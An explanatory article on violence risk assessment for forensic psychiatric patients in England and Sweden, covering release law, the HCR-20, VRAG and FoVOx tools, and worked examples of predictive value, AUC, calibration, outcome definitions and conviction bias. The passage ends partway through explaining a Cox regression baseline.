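# Violence risk assessment in forensic psychiatry: probabilistic models, their accuracy, their fairness and the ethics of using them

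## Violence risk estimates in forensic psychiatry: the background

Violence risk assessment in forensic psychiatry means estimating how likely a patient is to harm someone, usually within a stated period after leaving hospital. Forensic patients are people whom psychiatric services treat under legal compulsion after an offence or serious violence. Many live in secure hospitals, which are locked psychiatric hospitals for forensic patients, graded by level of security. Judges, tribunals, ministers and doctors use the estimate when deciding whether a patient may go out on leave, move to a less secure ward or go home. The estimate may be a doctor's opinion, a rating from a structured checklist or a percentage from a statistical model.

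Risk estimates matter so much because forensic detention often has no end date. A prison term usually depends on how serious the crime was, so a judge can fix its length at sentencing. Forensic patients are kept in hospital because they have a mental disorder and are a danger to others, and nobody can know in advance when either will change. They are therefore released only when someone with the authority to decide concludes that it is safe enough. England and Sweden give that authority to different people.

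### Detention and release in England

In England and Wales, a court that convicts a person with a mental disorder can make a hospital order, which sends the person to hospital for treatment. The clinician in charge can later end the detention, but the Crown Court can remove that power by adding a restriction order under section 41 of the *Mental Health Act 1983*. The court must consider the nature of the offence, the person's record and the risk of further offences, and find the restriction necessary to protect the public from serious harm. At least one doctor must give evidence in person. A restriction order has no expiry date. While it lasts, the clinician needs the consent of the Secretary of State for Justice to grant leave, transfer the patient or discharge them, and must report to the minister on the patient at least once a year.

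People can also become restricted patients without a hospital order from a convicting court. The Ministry of Justice's *Notes and Definitions accompanying Restricted Patients Statistics, England and Wales* (2025) lists defendants found unfit to plead or not guilty by reason of insanity, prisoners whom the minister transfers to hospital during a sentence or while awaiting trial, and offenders who receive a prison sentence with a direction to go to hospital first. A fixed prison sentence does not guarantee a fixed end to detention. A transferred prisoner's restrictions end on the earliest release date, but a prisoner who still needs hospital treatment then stays in hospital as an unrestricted patient.

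Restricted patients can leave hospital for the community in two ways. After a conditional discharge, the patient lives in the community and continues treatment, and the minister can recall them to hospital. An absolute discharge ends the power to detain or recall. The minister or a tribunal can order either kind. The tribunal is an independent judicial body and must discharge a patient who no longer meets the legal criteria for detention. *Restricted Patients Statistics, 2025 England and Wales* (2026) reports 7,998 restricted patients at the end of 2025, with 4,674 in hospital and 3,324 in the community on conditional discharge. Tribunals order most discharges, and their conditional discharges alone made up 58% of the 614 discharges into the community that year. About 88% of restricted patients had no prison sentence, so they had no release date. Patients on hospital orders with restrictions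 made up 12% of the year's admissions but 58% of the patients in hospital, which suggests that they stay a long time.

Since 18 February 2026, the minister or a tribunal has been able to discharge a patient on conditions that amount to a deprivation of liberty, such as continuous supervision in a staffed home. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Conditional discharge* describes the intended group as patients whose risks could be managed safely in the community only on those terms. The government's *Supervised discharge guidance* (2026) states that some of them would otherwise stay in hospital indefinitely. The conditions must be necessary to protect another person from serious harm. Clinical teams applying to the minister may attach a risk assessment, and the guidance names one, the HCR-20, which is a structured checklist.

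### Detention and release in Sweden

Swedish law has no insanity defence. Courts convict offenders with a severe mental disorder like anyone else and, in most such cases, sentence them to forensic psychiatric care. The sentence depends on the disorder, and Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* that the offence need not be a serious violent one. About 300 people a year receive this sentence and about 12,000 go to prison, according to *Forensic psychiatric patients’ experiences of participating in administrative court proceedings* (2023), an interview study of the hearings at which courts review the care.

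For about 80% of the 300, the sentencing court adds a condition called special discharge review. *Ett ökat statligt ansvarstagande för den rättspsykiatriska vården* (Regeringen, 2026), a Swedish government directive from July, restates the test for it. The person must have committed the crime under the influence of a severe mental disorder, and that disorder must create a risk of relapse into serious crime. The first judgment lasts at most four months, and an administrative court can then extend the care by up to six months at a time, as often as it sees fit. According to *Information for you who are receiving forensic psychiatric care* (National Board of Health and Welfare, 2025), a brochure for patients, only the court can end care with special discharge review. Without it, the doctor must end care once the patient no longer meets the medical requirements. *Rättspsykiatrins (o)synliga inlåsningseffekter*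 (Warnemyr, 2022), a law thesis from Lund University, adds that before ending care under special discharge review, the court must find that the need for psychiatric care and the risk of serious reoffending both no longer exist. On that reading, a patient who no longer needs treatment can remain in compulsory care because of the risk alone.

A presiding judge and three lay judges hear each case. The chief physician speaks first, the patient and counsel reply, and an independent medical expert speaks last. When the chief physician proposes moving a patient under special discharge review to outpatient forensic care, the application must include a separate account of the risk of relapse into serious crime. The court therefore has a doctor's written estimate before the hearing. The 20 patients in the interview study, all under special discharge review on high-security wards, thought that the doctor's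 view decided the outcome. Some described hearings that lasted five to ten minutes and that they believed had been decided beforehand. The courts had so far kept these patients in hospital, so their accounts cannot show how often judges overrule doctors.

Factors other than risk can prolong a stay. According to the government's directive, some patients whom the chief physician considers ready for outpatient care remain in hospital because the municipality has not arranged suitable housing. Sivak and colleagues found a median treatment time of 54 months among 767 patients who left Swedish forensic care between 2014 and 2023. This time runs to the end of outpatient care, and the median would be higher if it included patients still waiting to leave. In England, many patients move from a secure hospital to ordinary psychiatric services without forensic supervision, so "discharge" can refer to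 quite different points in Swedish and English studies.

### Three ways of estimating risk

Both countries make liberty depend on risk, but neither sets a numerical threshold. A tribunal therefore has no rule for whether a 15% chance of violence makes detention "necessary". It must decide what someone else's estimate justifies, and the form of the estimate affects how well it can do so.

The oldest method is unaided clinical judgement. A psychiatrist or psychologist reads the file, interviews the patient, talks to ward staff and forms an opinion, with no set list of factors to consider and no rule for weighing them. The decision-maker receives a reasoned account of one person, which can include facts that no checklist covers, such as a threat against a particular neighbour. However, the decision-maker has no way to check that account. Two clinicians can weigh the same file differently, and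 their opinions have no known error rate. According to Sivak and colleagues' summary of the research, this method has limited reliability (agreement between assessors) and limited success in prediction.

Structured professional judgement gives the clinician a fixed list of risk factors to consider but leaves the overall judgement to them. The best-known example is the HCR-20 (Historical, Clinical and Risk Management-20), which has 20 factors, ten about the patient's history and the rest about present mental state and future circumstances. The assessor rates each factor, considers which ones matter for this patient, and judges the overall risk without using a formula, typically as low, moderate or high. The decision-maker can see which factors the assessor considered and usually gets a plan for managing them. However, "high" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, and assessors may disagree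 about whether the same risk is high or moderate.

An actuarial tool combines risk factors by a fixed rule into a score or probability, so two people who enter the same facts get the same answer. FoVOx, developed on Swedish data, uses 12 items that services already record, including age, sex, previous violent crime and diagnosis, to estimate the probability of a conviction for violence within one or two years of discharge. Researchers can later compare this estimate with what happened. The rule uses only the listed factors, so the developers present FoVOx as a baseline to set beside a clinical evaluation, not as a replacement.

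Lee, Buchman and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, distinguish static risk factors, such as age at first offence, from dynamic ones that treatment might change, such as current symptoms or drug use. If a tool relies mainly on static factors, years of successful treatment will barely lower a patient's score, which is a serious limitation when release depends on a fall in risk.

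*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of more than 400 instruments for assessing the risk of violence and offending. European guidelines recommend structured professional judgement for forensic psychiatry but do not specify a tool, while American guidelines treat the instruments as a useful memory aid. Sivak and colleagues consider both structured professional judgement and actuarial tools more accurate and transparent than unaided judgement, and they see particular advantages in actuarial tools. Their co-author Seena Fazel helped to develop one such tool, FoVOx, which is a reason to examine the measurements as well as their conclusions.

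### Measuring an estimate: an invented example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 forensic patients about to leave hospital, 100 will commit a violent offence within two years. The base rate, the share of a defined group that has the outcome within a defined period, is therefore 10%. This is realistic, since Ogonah and colleagues put violent reconviction within two years of discharge at roughly 12%. A risk assessment tool gives each patient a score and "flags" everyone who scores at or above a chosen threshold as high risk.

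Sensitivity is the share of people who become violent whom the tool had flagged. Specificity is the share of people who do not become violent whom the tool had not flagged. Set both at 70%:

| | Become violent | Do not become violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A tribunal considering a flagged patient needs the figures in the top row. Of the 340 patients flagged as "high risk", 70 become violent, so the positive predictive value is about 21%. Nearly four out of five flagged patients would harm nobody in those two years. The value is far below 70% because the patients who will not become violent outnumber the others nine to one, so a 30% error rate among them produces more flags than a 70% success rate among the rest. A flag still roughly doubles a patient's risk, from 10% to 21%, while an unflagged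 patient's risk falls to 4.5% (30 in 660).

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table. It is the general rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and it is simplest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the tool flags people who become violent than people who do not. Here the odds before are 100 to 900, or 1/9, and the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.30, or 7/3.

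$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{7}{3}=\frac{7}{27}$$

Odds of 7 to 27 mean 7 violent patients for every 27 others, a probability of 7/34, or again about 21%. The rule separates the tool's contribution from the group's. If the same tool were used in a group with a base rate of 30%, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the odds of violence would be 3/7 before a flag and 1 after it, so a flagged patient would have a 50% chance of becoming violent.

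Sensitivity and specificity both change when the threshold moves, whereas the AUC (area under the curve) summarises the scores across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who becomes violent scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.70 means that the scores put 63,000 of them in the right order. It does not mean that 70% of flagged patients become violent. The invented tool's accuracy is similar to that of real ones. A yes-or-no flag with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity has an AUC of exactly 0.70, and Ogonah and colleagues found pooled values between 0.64 and 0.72 for the four tools whose tests they could combine.

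An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability a tool produces would leave its AUC unchanged, even though each patient's stated risk would be half as high. Checking calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the rates later observed, would reveal the error. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 patients given a 10% risk go on to be violent. A court that reads a percentage in a report is relying on calibration, yet Ogonah and colleagues found that only one of the 50 studies they reviewed reported it.

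### The two errors

Suppose the authorities keep every flagged patient in hospital and release everyone else. They detain 270 false positives, people flagged as high risk who would not have become violent, and release 30 people who then commit a violent offence. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 30 but add to the 270, and raising it would do the reverse. Deciding how to weigh these errors requires moral and legal judgment as much as statistics.

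Wrongly releasing a patient is also more visible than wrongly detaining one. When a released patient attacks someone, there is a victim, a police investigation and often a public inquiry into the decision. Lee and colleagues report the concern that preventive detention takes away people's rights because of a risk that may never materialise. A detained patient who would not have been violent has almost no way to prove it, because the only conclusive evidence would be two years outside without violence.

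## Defining the outcome, the period and the base rate

Counting either kind of error requires deciding who "became violent", and that depends on which sources researchers use. Constantinou, Freestone and colleagues (2015), in *Causal inference for violence risk management and decision support in forensic psychiatry*, used data on 386 patients who had left medium secure hospitals in England and Wales. Within 12 months, 86 of them (22.28%) had been violent according to interviews and records, but only 20 (5.18%) had been convicted of violence.

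Both figures are correct, so one assessor could tell a tribunal that the risk of violence is about 22% and another that it is about 5%, even if they agree on everything about the patient. The choice of outcome also changes what a "high risk" flag means. If the invented tool with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity worked equally well for both outcomes, a flagged patient in this cohort would have a 40% chance of being violent and an 11% chance of being convicted of violence.

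### Which acts count

The researchers who collected the English data followed patients who left 32 medium secure units for the community in the year from September 2010 (Coid, Kallis and colleagues, 2015, *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*). Six and 12 months after discharge, they interviewed a member of staff who knew each patient well, read the case notes and checked the Police National Computer, but did not interview the patients. Violence included sexual assaults, assaults with a weapon, threats made with a weapon in hand, and any battery (such as hitting or shoving), with or without injury. Verbal threats alone did not count.

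The 22% therefore covers everything from a stabbing to a shove that left no mark, and Constantinou and colleagues note that the incidents clinicians reported were mainly minor. So some of the gap between 22% and 5% is violence that no prosecutor would have taken to court, rather than crime that the police missed.

The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, an American project, allows a cleaner comparison because it kept the definition of violence fixed and varied only the source of information. In the 1990s its researchers followed patients aged 18 to 40 who had left non-forensic psychiatric wards in three cities. According to University of Virginia School of Law's *MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Data*, they interviewed each patient and someone who knew the patient, usually a relative, every ten weeks for a year. They also collected arrest and rehospitalisation records. "Violence"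 meant battery that caused injury, sexual assault, assault with a weapon or a threat with a weapon in hand. The researchers counted battery without injury separately, as "other aggressive acts".

Heilbrun and Witte (1999) report in *The MacArthur Risk Assessment Study* that official records alone showed violence by 4.5% of patients, and that adding the patients' and informants' accounts raised the figure to 27.5%. For other aggressive acts, the figure rose from 8.8% to 56.1%. About five in six of the patients who had been violent by the stricter definition had no official record of it.

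The English definition combines both MacArthur categories, so England's 22% should be compared with an American figure of at least 56%. But the English researchers never asked the patients about their violence, and forensic patients often live under closer supervision, so the difference does not establish that ordinary psychiatric patients are more than twice as violent as forensic ones.

Swedish researchers count convictions. *Prediction of violent crime on discharge from secure psychiatric hospitals* (Wolf, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2018), the study that produced FoVOx, followed 2,248 patients through national registers. Its definition of violent crime covers homicide, assault, robbery, arson, sexual offences, and threats and harassment, including some acts that the English definition leaves out. For Britain, *Improving risk management for violence in mental health services* (Coid, Ullrich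 and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier sample of 959 patients from medium secure hospitals.

| Patients | Outcome | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English cohort (386) | Violence in interviews or records | 12 months | 22.3% |
| English cohort (386) | Violent conviction | 12 months | 5.2% |
| Earlier UK sample (959) | Violent conviction | 24 months | 6% |
| Swedish forensic patients (2,248) | Violent conviction | 12 months | 6.9% |
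| Swedish forensic patients (2,248) | Violent conviction | 24 months | 10.9% |
| Swedish forensic patients (2,248) | Serious violent conviction | 24 months | 1.5% |
| MacArthur non-forensic patients | Violence in official records | 12 months | 4.5% |
| MacArthur non-forensic patients | Violence in any source | 12 months | 27.5% |

The last two Swedish rows matter most to a court. The Swedish test for special discharge review concerns relapse into serious crime, but FoVOx estimates the chance of any violent conviction, which was seven times as common as a serious one. A judge who reads a FoVOx figure of 11% as the risk of serious crime could therefore greatly overestimate that risk. The same problem arises in England, where a restriction order depends on serious harm, which neither English figure measures.

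Heilbrun and Witte trace much of this confusion to the word "dangerousness", which merges the kind of harm with its probability. If one patient is likely to push someone and another has a small chance of killing someone, a single percentage for "violence" can rank the first as the greater risk.

### What each source misses

An act of violence becomes a conviction only if someone reports it, the police charge a suspect and a prosecutor secures a guilty verdict. If 40% of the remaining cases dropped out at each step (an invented figure), only 22% of acts would end in conviction.

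Many violent acts probably go unreported to the police because the victims know the patient. In a published debate about the MacArthur study, Torrey, Stanley and colleagues report that 51% of the violent acts targeted family members and 14% targeted strangers. Relatives may want help more than a prosecution. In *Violence risk and mental disorders (VIORMED-2)*, an Italian study of patients with a history of violence, police had arrested only 23.4% of them for that violence.

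Staff are also victims of violence, and they can respond without reporting a crime. They can change a patient's medication, move the patient to another ward or, after a conditional discharge, ask the minister to order a recall. The register then shows a readmission but no crime. Staff may not file an internal report either. *Case-controlled Analysis of Patient-based Risk Factors for Assault in the Healthcare Workplace* cites reporting rates as low as 19% for assaults on healthcare workers.

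Legal rules also affect which acts are counted. Wolf and colleagues chose convictions as their outcome because Sweden has no insanity defence. In England, a patient found not guilty by reason of insanity has no conviction to count. Courts also take time, so an assault in month 11 may not lead to a verdict until month 20. Sivak and colleagues therefore use the date of the offence, however late the conviction comes.

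Interviews miss violence for different reasons. Staff know more about a patient on an open ward than about one in a private flat. *Validity of Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, a study of Japanese forensic outpatients, relied on the staff in charge of each case and warns that they may have under-reported violence. Patients can describe what nobody else saw, but they can also lie or refuse to take part. Of the patients with schizophrenia whom the MacArthur researchers approached, 43.7% refused.

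The English researchers had permission to work without patients' consent, so refusals did not reduce their sample. They still lacked 12-month information on some patients, and the rate depends on whether the denominator includes them. For the second half of the year, Coid and colleagues report violence by 12.5% of the 344 patients with complete follow-up. Constantinou and colleagues give 11.4% of all 386, which in effect counts the missing patients as non-violent.

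Even thorough interview studies can produce different rates of violence. Torrey and Stanley cite a survey that interviewed 169 discharged patients and people close to them, and found that 14% of the patients committed serious violence in 18 months. That is about half the MacArthur rate, although the survey covered a longer period. The MacArthur researchers replied that the survey had not used official records. This can explain only a little of the difference, because records alone identified just 4.5% of the MacArthur patients as violent. Differences in the patients or the questions must account for most of it.

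Research on risk tools relies almost entirely on official records. Of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, 47 used recorded offences and three used reports from informants or patients. Six studies gave no definition of reoffending.

### How the bias gets into a model

A model learns to predict whatever outcome its developers give it. If that outcome is a conviction, then, leaving wrongful convictions aside, the model estimates a product:

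$$P(\text{conviction}) = P(\text{violence}) \times P(\text{conviction} \mid \text{violence})$$

The last term is the chance that a violent person is convicted. It depends on what victims, staff, police and courts do, as well as on what the patient did.

Suppose 100 patients move to staffed hostels and 100 to their own flats, and 20 in each group are violent within a year. Hostel staff deal with most incidents themselves, so only two hostel residents are convicted. Neighbours of the flats call the police, and eight tenants are convicted. A model trained on these convictions will put the risk at 2% for a hostel and 8% for a flat, making living in a flat a fourfold risk factor although the two groups were equally violent.

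Testing the model in the usual way would not expose the mistake. If the next year's convictions follow the same pattern, the predictions will match them and the model will look well calibrated. More data would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The same error arises when police charge one ethnic group more readily than another.

Most tools make this problem worse by using past convictions as a risk factor. A patient whom the police watch closely is more likely both to have an old conviction and to get a new one, so policing strengthens the link between past and new convictions.

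Measuring violence by convictions does less damage if every violent patient has the same chance of conviction. The stated probabilities then underestimate violence but still rank the patients correctly. Palo Alto University's *Non-Violent, Repeat Offenders Impact the Accuracy of Risk Assessments* summarises a study of 1,657 released prisoners in England and Wales. Adding self-reported violence to convictions raised the base rate but did not change the AUCs of the five tools. This is some evidence that relying on convictions does not distort the ranking, at least for prisoners, but it does not show that the percentages are accurate. An unchanged overall AUC can also hide errors that fall on one group.

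Training on a broader measure of violence helps, but the estimates still leave out violence that the new source doesn't record. The Bayesian network that Constantinou and colleagues built on the English cohort predicts violence that staff knew about, so its estimates will be too low for patients whom staff rarely see.

### When the clock starts and stops

A rate for one period does not convert easily into a rate for another. In Wolf and colleagues' cohort, 155 patients committed a violent offence in the first year and another 89 first did so in the second. Doubling the first-year rate would give a two-year rate of 13.8%, but the actual rate was 10.9%. Adding the counts from separate periods can also mislead. In the English cohort, 53 patients were violent in the first six months and 44 in the next six, but 11 were violent in both, so the total was 86 patients.

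Researchers often report a rate per person-year (one person followed for one year) instead of a rate over a fixed period. Ogonah and colleagues cite a pooled figure of 3,902 violent reoffences per 100,000 person-years, or about 4% a year. An average like this doesn't show any early peak or the large differences between studies. Wolf and colleagues cite rates from 486 per 100,000 person-years in Norway to 8,403 in one study from England and Wales.

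Studies also begin follow-up at different points. Wolf and colleagues begin it when the patient leaves hospital. Sivak and colleagues, testing the same tool on later patients, begin it when all compulsory care ends, including outpatient care. They argue that many patients move back and forth between ward and community, and that outpatients under compulsory care still live under close control. If a hypothetical patient leaves the ward in 2018, commits an assault in 2019 and finishes compulsory outpatient care in 2021, the assault counts only under the first definition, because under the second it happens before follow-up begins. In the English cohort, "community" included hostels and open psychiatric wards.

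A court needs the first kind of estimate when deciding whether to let someone leave the ward, and the second when deciding whether to end compulsory care.

Some patients drop out of view before the period ends. Statisticians call this censoring: the researchers know that the patient had not been violent up to a certain date, and know nothing after it. In an invented group of 100 patients, ten are violent in the first six months. Another 30 then leave the study without having been violent, and six of the remaining 60 are violent in the next six months. Dividing 16 violent patients by 100 gives 16%. An analysis that allows for censoring uses only the patients still under observation in each half-year. The chance of staying non-violent is 90% in each half, so the risk over the year is:

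$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 19\%$$

The higher figure, 19%, assumes that the 30 who left would have behaved like the 60 who stayed. That may be fair for people who emigrate, but it is doubtful for people who return to hospital, since many go back because they are getting worse. Where people leave by dying, 19% estimates the share who would harm someone if nobody died, while 16% is the share who actually do. Deaths make little difference over one or two years but a large difference over decades. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, in *Mortality, Rehospitalisation and Violent Crime in Forensic Psychiatric Patients Discharged from Hospital*, found that 30% of 6,520 Swedish forensic patients died during an average follow-up of 15.6 years.

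Wolf and colleagues continue follow-up when a patient is readmitted, and they count crimes committed during the new hospital stay. This keeps everyone in the study, but months on a locked ward then count as months of successful release. The MacArthur researchers acknowledged a similar effect in their study, where patients might have committed more violence if some had not been readmitted or jailed.

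### Supervision changes the rate

All these rates come from patients already judged safe enough to release, so they may be too low for someone whose detention is still in dispute.

Most discharged forensic patients also receive care or supervision meant to prevent the violence that the tool predicts. If a team rates a patient as high risk, visits every day and prevents an assault, the data show a high-risk patient who was not violent. A model trained on such cases will rate similar patients as fairly safe, which is accurate only while they receive the same visits.

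In the FoVOx study, patients who had spent a year or more in forensic hospital offended at 0.63 times the rate of otherwise similar patients with shorter stays. Wolf and colleagues think the long-stay patients were likely to be under statutory supervision after discharge. If that supervision explains the lower rate, a court that ended it because of a patient's lower FoVOx score would remove what had made the score low.

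The effect of supervision is hard to measure. MacArthur patients who regularly attended treatment sessions were less violent, but the researchers warned that people unlikely to be violent may also be more likely to attend. Supervision also affects detection, because staff who visit often will see more minor incidents. If they respond by recalling the patient to hospital, fewer incidents will reach a court. Closer supervision could therefore raise the rate of recorded incidents and lower the rate of convictions, even if patients' behaviour stayed the same.

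### What a stated risk must specify

Anyone who writes or reads a risk estimate should be able to find these details in it:

- **Outcome:** which acts count, and how serious they must be.
- **Source:** convictions, arrests, staff reports, patients' own accounts or a combination.
- **Period:** the number of months or years.
- **Starting point:** leaving the ward, or leaving all compulsory care.
- **Group:** whose rate it is, from which country and which years.
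- **Conditions:** the supervision, treatment and housing that the estimate assumes.
- **Losses:** how the researchers treated people who died, emigrated or went back to hospital.

A hypothetical report might read: "Of 100 patients like Mr A who move from a medium secure ward to a staffed hostel and remain under supervision, we expect about five to commit a violent offence in the first 12 months and be convicted of it. We expect more to be violent without being convicted."

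## Turning risk factors into a probability with scales and regression

A figure such as "about five in 100" comes from counting what happened to earlier patients with similar risk factors. But as the number of factors grows, exact matches become too rare to count. Twelve yes-or-no factors make 4,096 combinations, so even among the 2,248 patients in the FoVOx study, many combinations would not occur. Developers therefore assume that each factor shifts the risk by roughly the same amount whatever the patient's other characteristics. They give each factor a weight, add up the weights, and look up the risk that goes with the total.

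### The VRAG: points and bands

Harris, Rice and Quinsey (1993), in *Violent recidivism of mentally disordered offenders*, built the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) from a sample of 618 men facing serious charges who had passed through a psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) reports that the developers followed the men for an average of 6.8 years after discharge and counted charges as well as convictions. By that measure, 31% were violent again. The developers compared the rate among men with each characteristic to the rate in the whole sample, and gave more points for larger differences.

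*Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*, a scoring form used in Tennessee, gives the points. The last column scores an invented patient, Mr B, who has schizophrenia. He put another man in hospital at 30, and is now 36 and about to be discharged. The "index offence" is the offence that led to his admission.

| Item | Points | Mr B |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with both parents to age 16 | yes −2, no +3 | −2 |
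| Problems at elementary school | none −1, slight or moderate +2, severe +5 | +2 |
| Signs of alcohol problems, out of five | none −1, one or two 0, three +1, four or five +2 | 0 |
| Marital status | ever married −2, never married +1 | +1 |
| Earlier non-violent offences (weighted count) | 0: −2, 1 or 2: 0, 3 or more: +3 | 0 |
| Failure on an earlier conditional release | no 0, yes +3 | 0 |
| Age at index offence | 39 or over −5, 34–38 −2, 28–33 −1, 27: 0, 26 or under +2 | −1 |
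| Worst injury to a victim | death −2, hospital stay 0, treated and released +1, slight or none +2 | 0 |
| Any female victim | yes −1, no +1 | +1 |
| Personality disorder | no −2, yes +3 | −2 |
| Schizophrenia | yes −3, no +1 | −3 |
| Psychopathy Checklist score | 9 or under −3, 10–14 −1, 15–24 0, 25–34 +4, 35 or over +12 | 0 |

Mr B's total is −4, on a scale from −24 to +38. The developers grouped the totals into nine bands, and the rate of violence in each band is the prediction for anyone who later scores in it.

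| Total score | Share of the 618 men | Violent again within seven years |
|---|---|---|
| −22 or lower | 1.8% | 0% |
| −21 to −15 | 11.5% | 8% |
| −14 to −8 | 16.3% | 12% |
| −7 to −1 | 18.0% | 17% |
| 0 to 6 | 18.8% | 35% |
| 7 to 13 | 15.5% | 44% |
| 14 to 20 | 12.0% | 55% |
| 21 to 27 | 4.7% | 76% |
| 28 or higher | 1.5% | 100% |

Mr B's stated risk is 17%. The points behind it only compare the men in this sample with one another, so some of the weights look perverse. Schizophrenia takes off three points and killing the victim takes off two. The men with schizophrenia reoffended less often than the other men facing serious charges, but that doesn't mean schizophrenia makes anybody safer. If Mr B had a personality disorder instead of schizophrenia, he would score nine points more and his stated risk would be 35%.

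The bands are also cruder than the percentages make them look. A man who offended at 27 scores one point more than a man who offended at 28, and if that point takes him from −1 to 0, his stated risk doubles. The 100% in the top band is based on about nine men. If the true rate were 80%, there would still be about a 13% chance that all nine would reoffend. The Tennessee form replaces the percentages with three labels, and its "medium" label covers scores from −7 to +13, with rates from 17% to 44%. Under the form's instructions, assessors do not give women a category, because research had not shown that the scale predicts violence by women.

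Rice, Harris and Lang revised the tool in 2013 as the VRAG-R, by which time they had followed some of the men for up to 49 years. According to *Keep out of trouble*, a validation study in a correctional sample, they wanted simpler scoring and a single scale that would also replace a related tool for sex offenders. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* (Wirove, Olver and Haag, 2022) describes the changes. The VRAG-R drops the items on schizophrenia, personality disorder, the victim's injury and the victim's sex. It replaces the full Psychopathy Checklist score with the part covering antisocial behaviour, and adds items on violent offences, sexual offences, earlier imprisonment and conduct disorder in childhood. The alcohol item now includes drugs.

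The VRAG-R still has 12 items and nine bands, but the bands now hold roughly equal numbers of people, so the top band's rate no longer depends on a handful of them. The five-year rates run from 8% in the lowest band to 80% in the highest. Small scoring differences can still change a person's band. When two raters scored the same 30 files, their totals agreed almost perfectly, yet they put 13 patients in different bands, nearly always neighbouring ones. A one-band difference can change the estimate substantially, since the top two bands have rates of 58% and 80%.

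### The HCR-20: a list without a formula

The HCR-20 covers some of the same ground, but its authors left out the arithmetic. *The utility of the Historical Clinical Risk -20 Scale*, a British study of patients moving out of high security, lists the items in the second version:

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Historical (10) | Previous violence, young age at first violence, unstable relationships, employment problems, substance use, major mental illness, psychopathy, early maladjustment, personality disorder, failure under earlier supervision |
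| Clinical (5) | Lack of insight, negative attitudes, active symptoms of major mental illness, impulsivity, poor response to treatment |
| Risk management (5) | Unworkable plans, exposure to destabilising influences, lack of personal support, non-compliance with treatment, stress |

The clinician's final judgement depends on how the items interact in one person. Suppose two patients both have substance use problems and little support. One has been violent only after taking amphetamines, and the other was violent for years before he first used drugs. Their ratings on those items are identical, so a points scale would treat them alike, but a clinician can conclude that drug testing would help the first man much more than the second, for whom it would do little. Assessors call this kind of explanation a formulation, and the Risk Management Authority's *RATED* (2021) lists a case study on producing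 one with the tool's third version.

Converting the result into a percentage would defeat much of the purpose. The risk management items depend on where the patient is going, so the same man may rate badly for his own flat and well for a staffed hostel. The team is supposed to change the plan until the ratings improve, and a probability based on the first rating would then be out of date. *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* lists further objections to strictly actuarial tools, including that they may not apply beyond the sample used to develop them.

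Nobody can check an HCR-20 judgement for calibration, however, because it contains no number to compare with the outcome. Making the judgement also takes time. Wolf and colleagues put the first assessment with a structured tool at about 16 person-hours, and cited that time as a reason to build something quicker.

### FoVOx: a regression instead of points

FoVOx uses Cox regression, a method for data in which people reach an event at different times and some never reach it. It models the hazard, the rate at which patients who have not yet offended do so at a given moment. Each factor multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount, its hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that patients with the factor offend at twice the rate of otherwise similar patients without it. The model assumes that the ratio is the same in month 20 as in month 2.

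Wolf and colleagues sorted the candidate factors into two groups before they looked at the data. They included factors with good support from earlier research, such as age, sex, diagnosis and previous violence, whatever the results. From the second group, they removed the weakest factor, refitted the model and repeated this until every factor left in that group had a p-value of 0.1 or below. This step removed education, marital status, earlier forensic admissions and lifetime alcohol disorder. Fixing the procedure in advance made it harder to pick factors that fitted this sample by chance.

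The weight in the last column is the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios.

| Factor | Hazard ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.43 | −0.84 |
| Each extra year of age at discharge | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Previous violent crime | 3.22 | +1.17 |
| Previous serious violent crime | 0.64 | −0.45 |
| Main diagnosis bipolar disorder* | 1.82 | +0.60 |
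| Main diagnosis depression* | 1.33 | +0.29 |
| Main diagnosis anxiety disorder* | 1.12 | +0.11 |
| Other main diagnosis* | 1.36 | +0.31 |
| Drug use disorder at admission or discharge | 0.89 | −0.12 |
| Alcohol use disorder at admission or discharge | 1.26 | +0.23 |
| Personality disorder | 1.36 | +0.31 |
| Employed before admission | 0.56 | −0.58 |
| Five or more earlier psychiatric admissions | 0.63 | −0.46 |
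| Drug use disorder at any time in life | 2.22 | +0.80 |
| A year or more in forensic hospital | 0.63 | −0.46 |

*Compared with schizophrenia and related disorders.

Some rows must be read together. Anyone with a conviction for a serious violent crime also has one for a violent crime, so both rows apply. Together they give 3.22 × 0.64 = 2.06, about double the hazard of someone with no violent record, although the 0.64 alone seems to show a lower risk. A current drug problem also seems harmless at 0.89 only because the lifetime row already counts it. That estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, but the researchers had decided in advance to keep it in the model.

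Hazard ratios only compare patients. To get a probability, the model also needs a baseline, written S₀(t): the chance that a reference patient gets to time t without a violent offence. The formula is

$$\text{risk by time } t = 1 - S_0(t)^{\exp(\text{weighted sum})}$$

If a reference patient has a 96% chance of getting through two years without offending, doubling his hazard is like making him live through those two years twice. His chance falls to 0.96 × 0.96, or 0.96 to the power of 2, which is about 92%.

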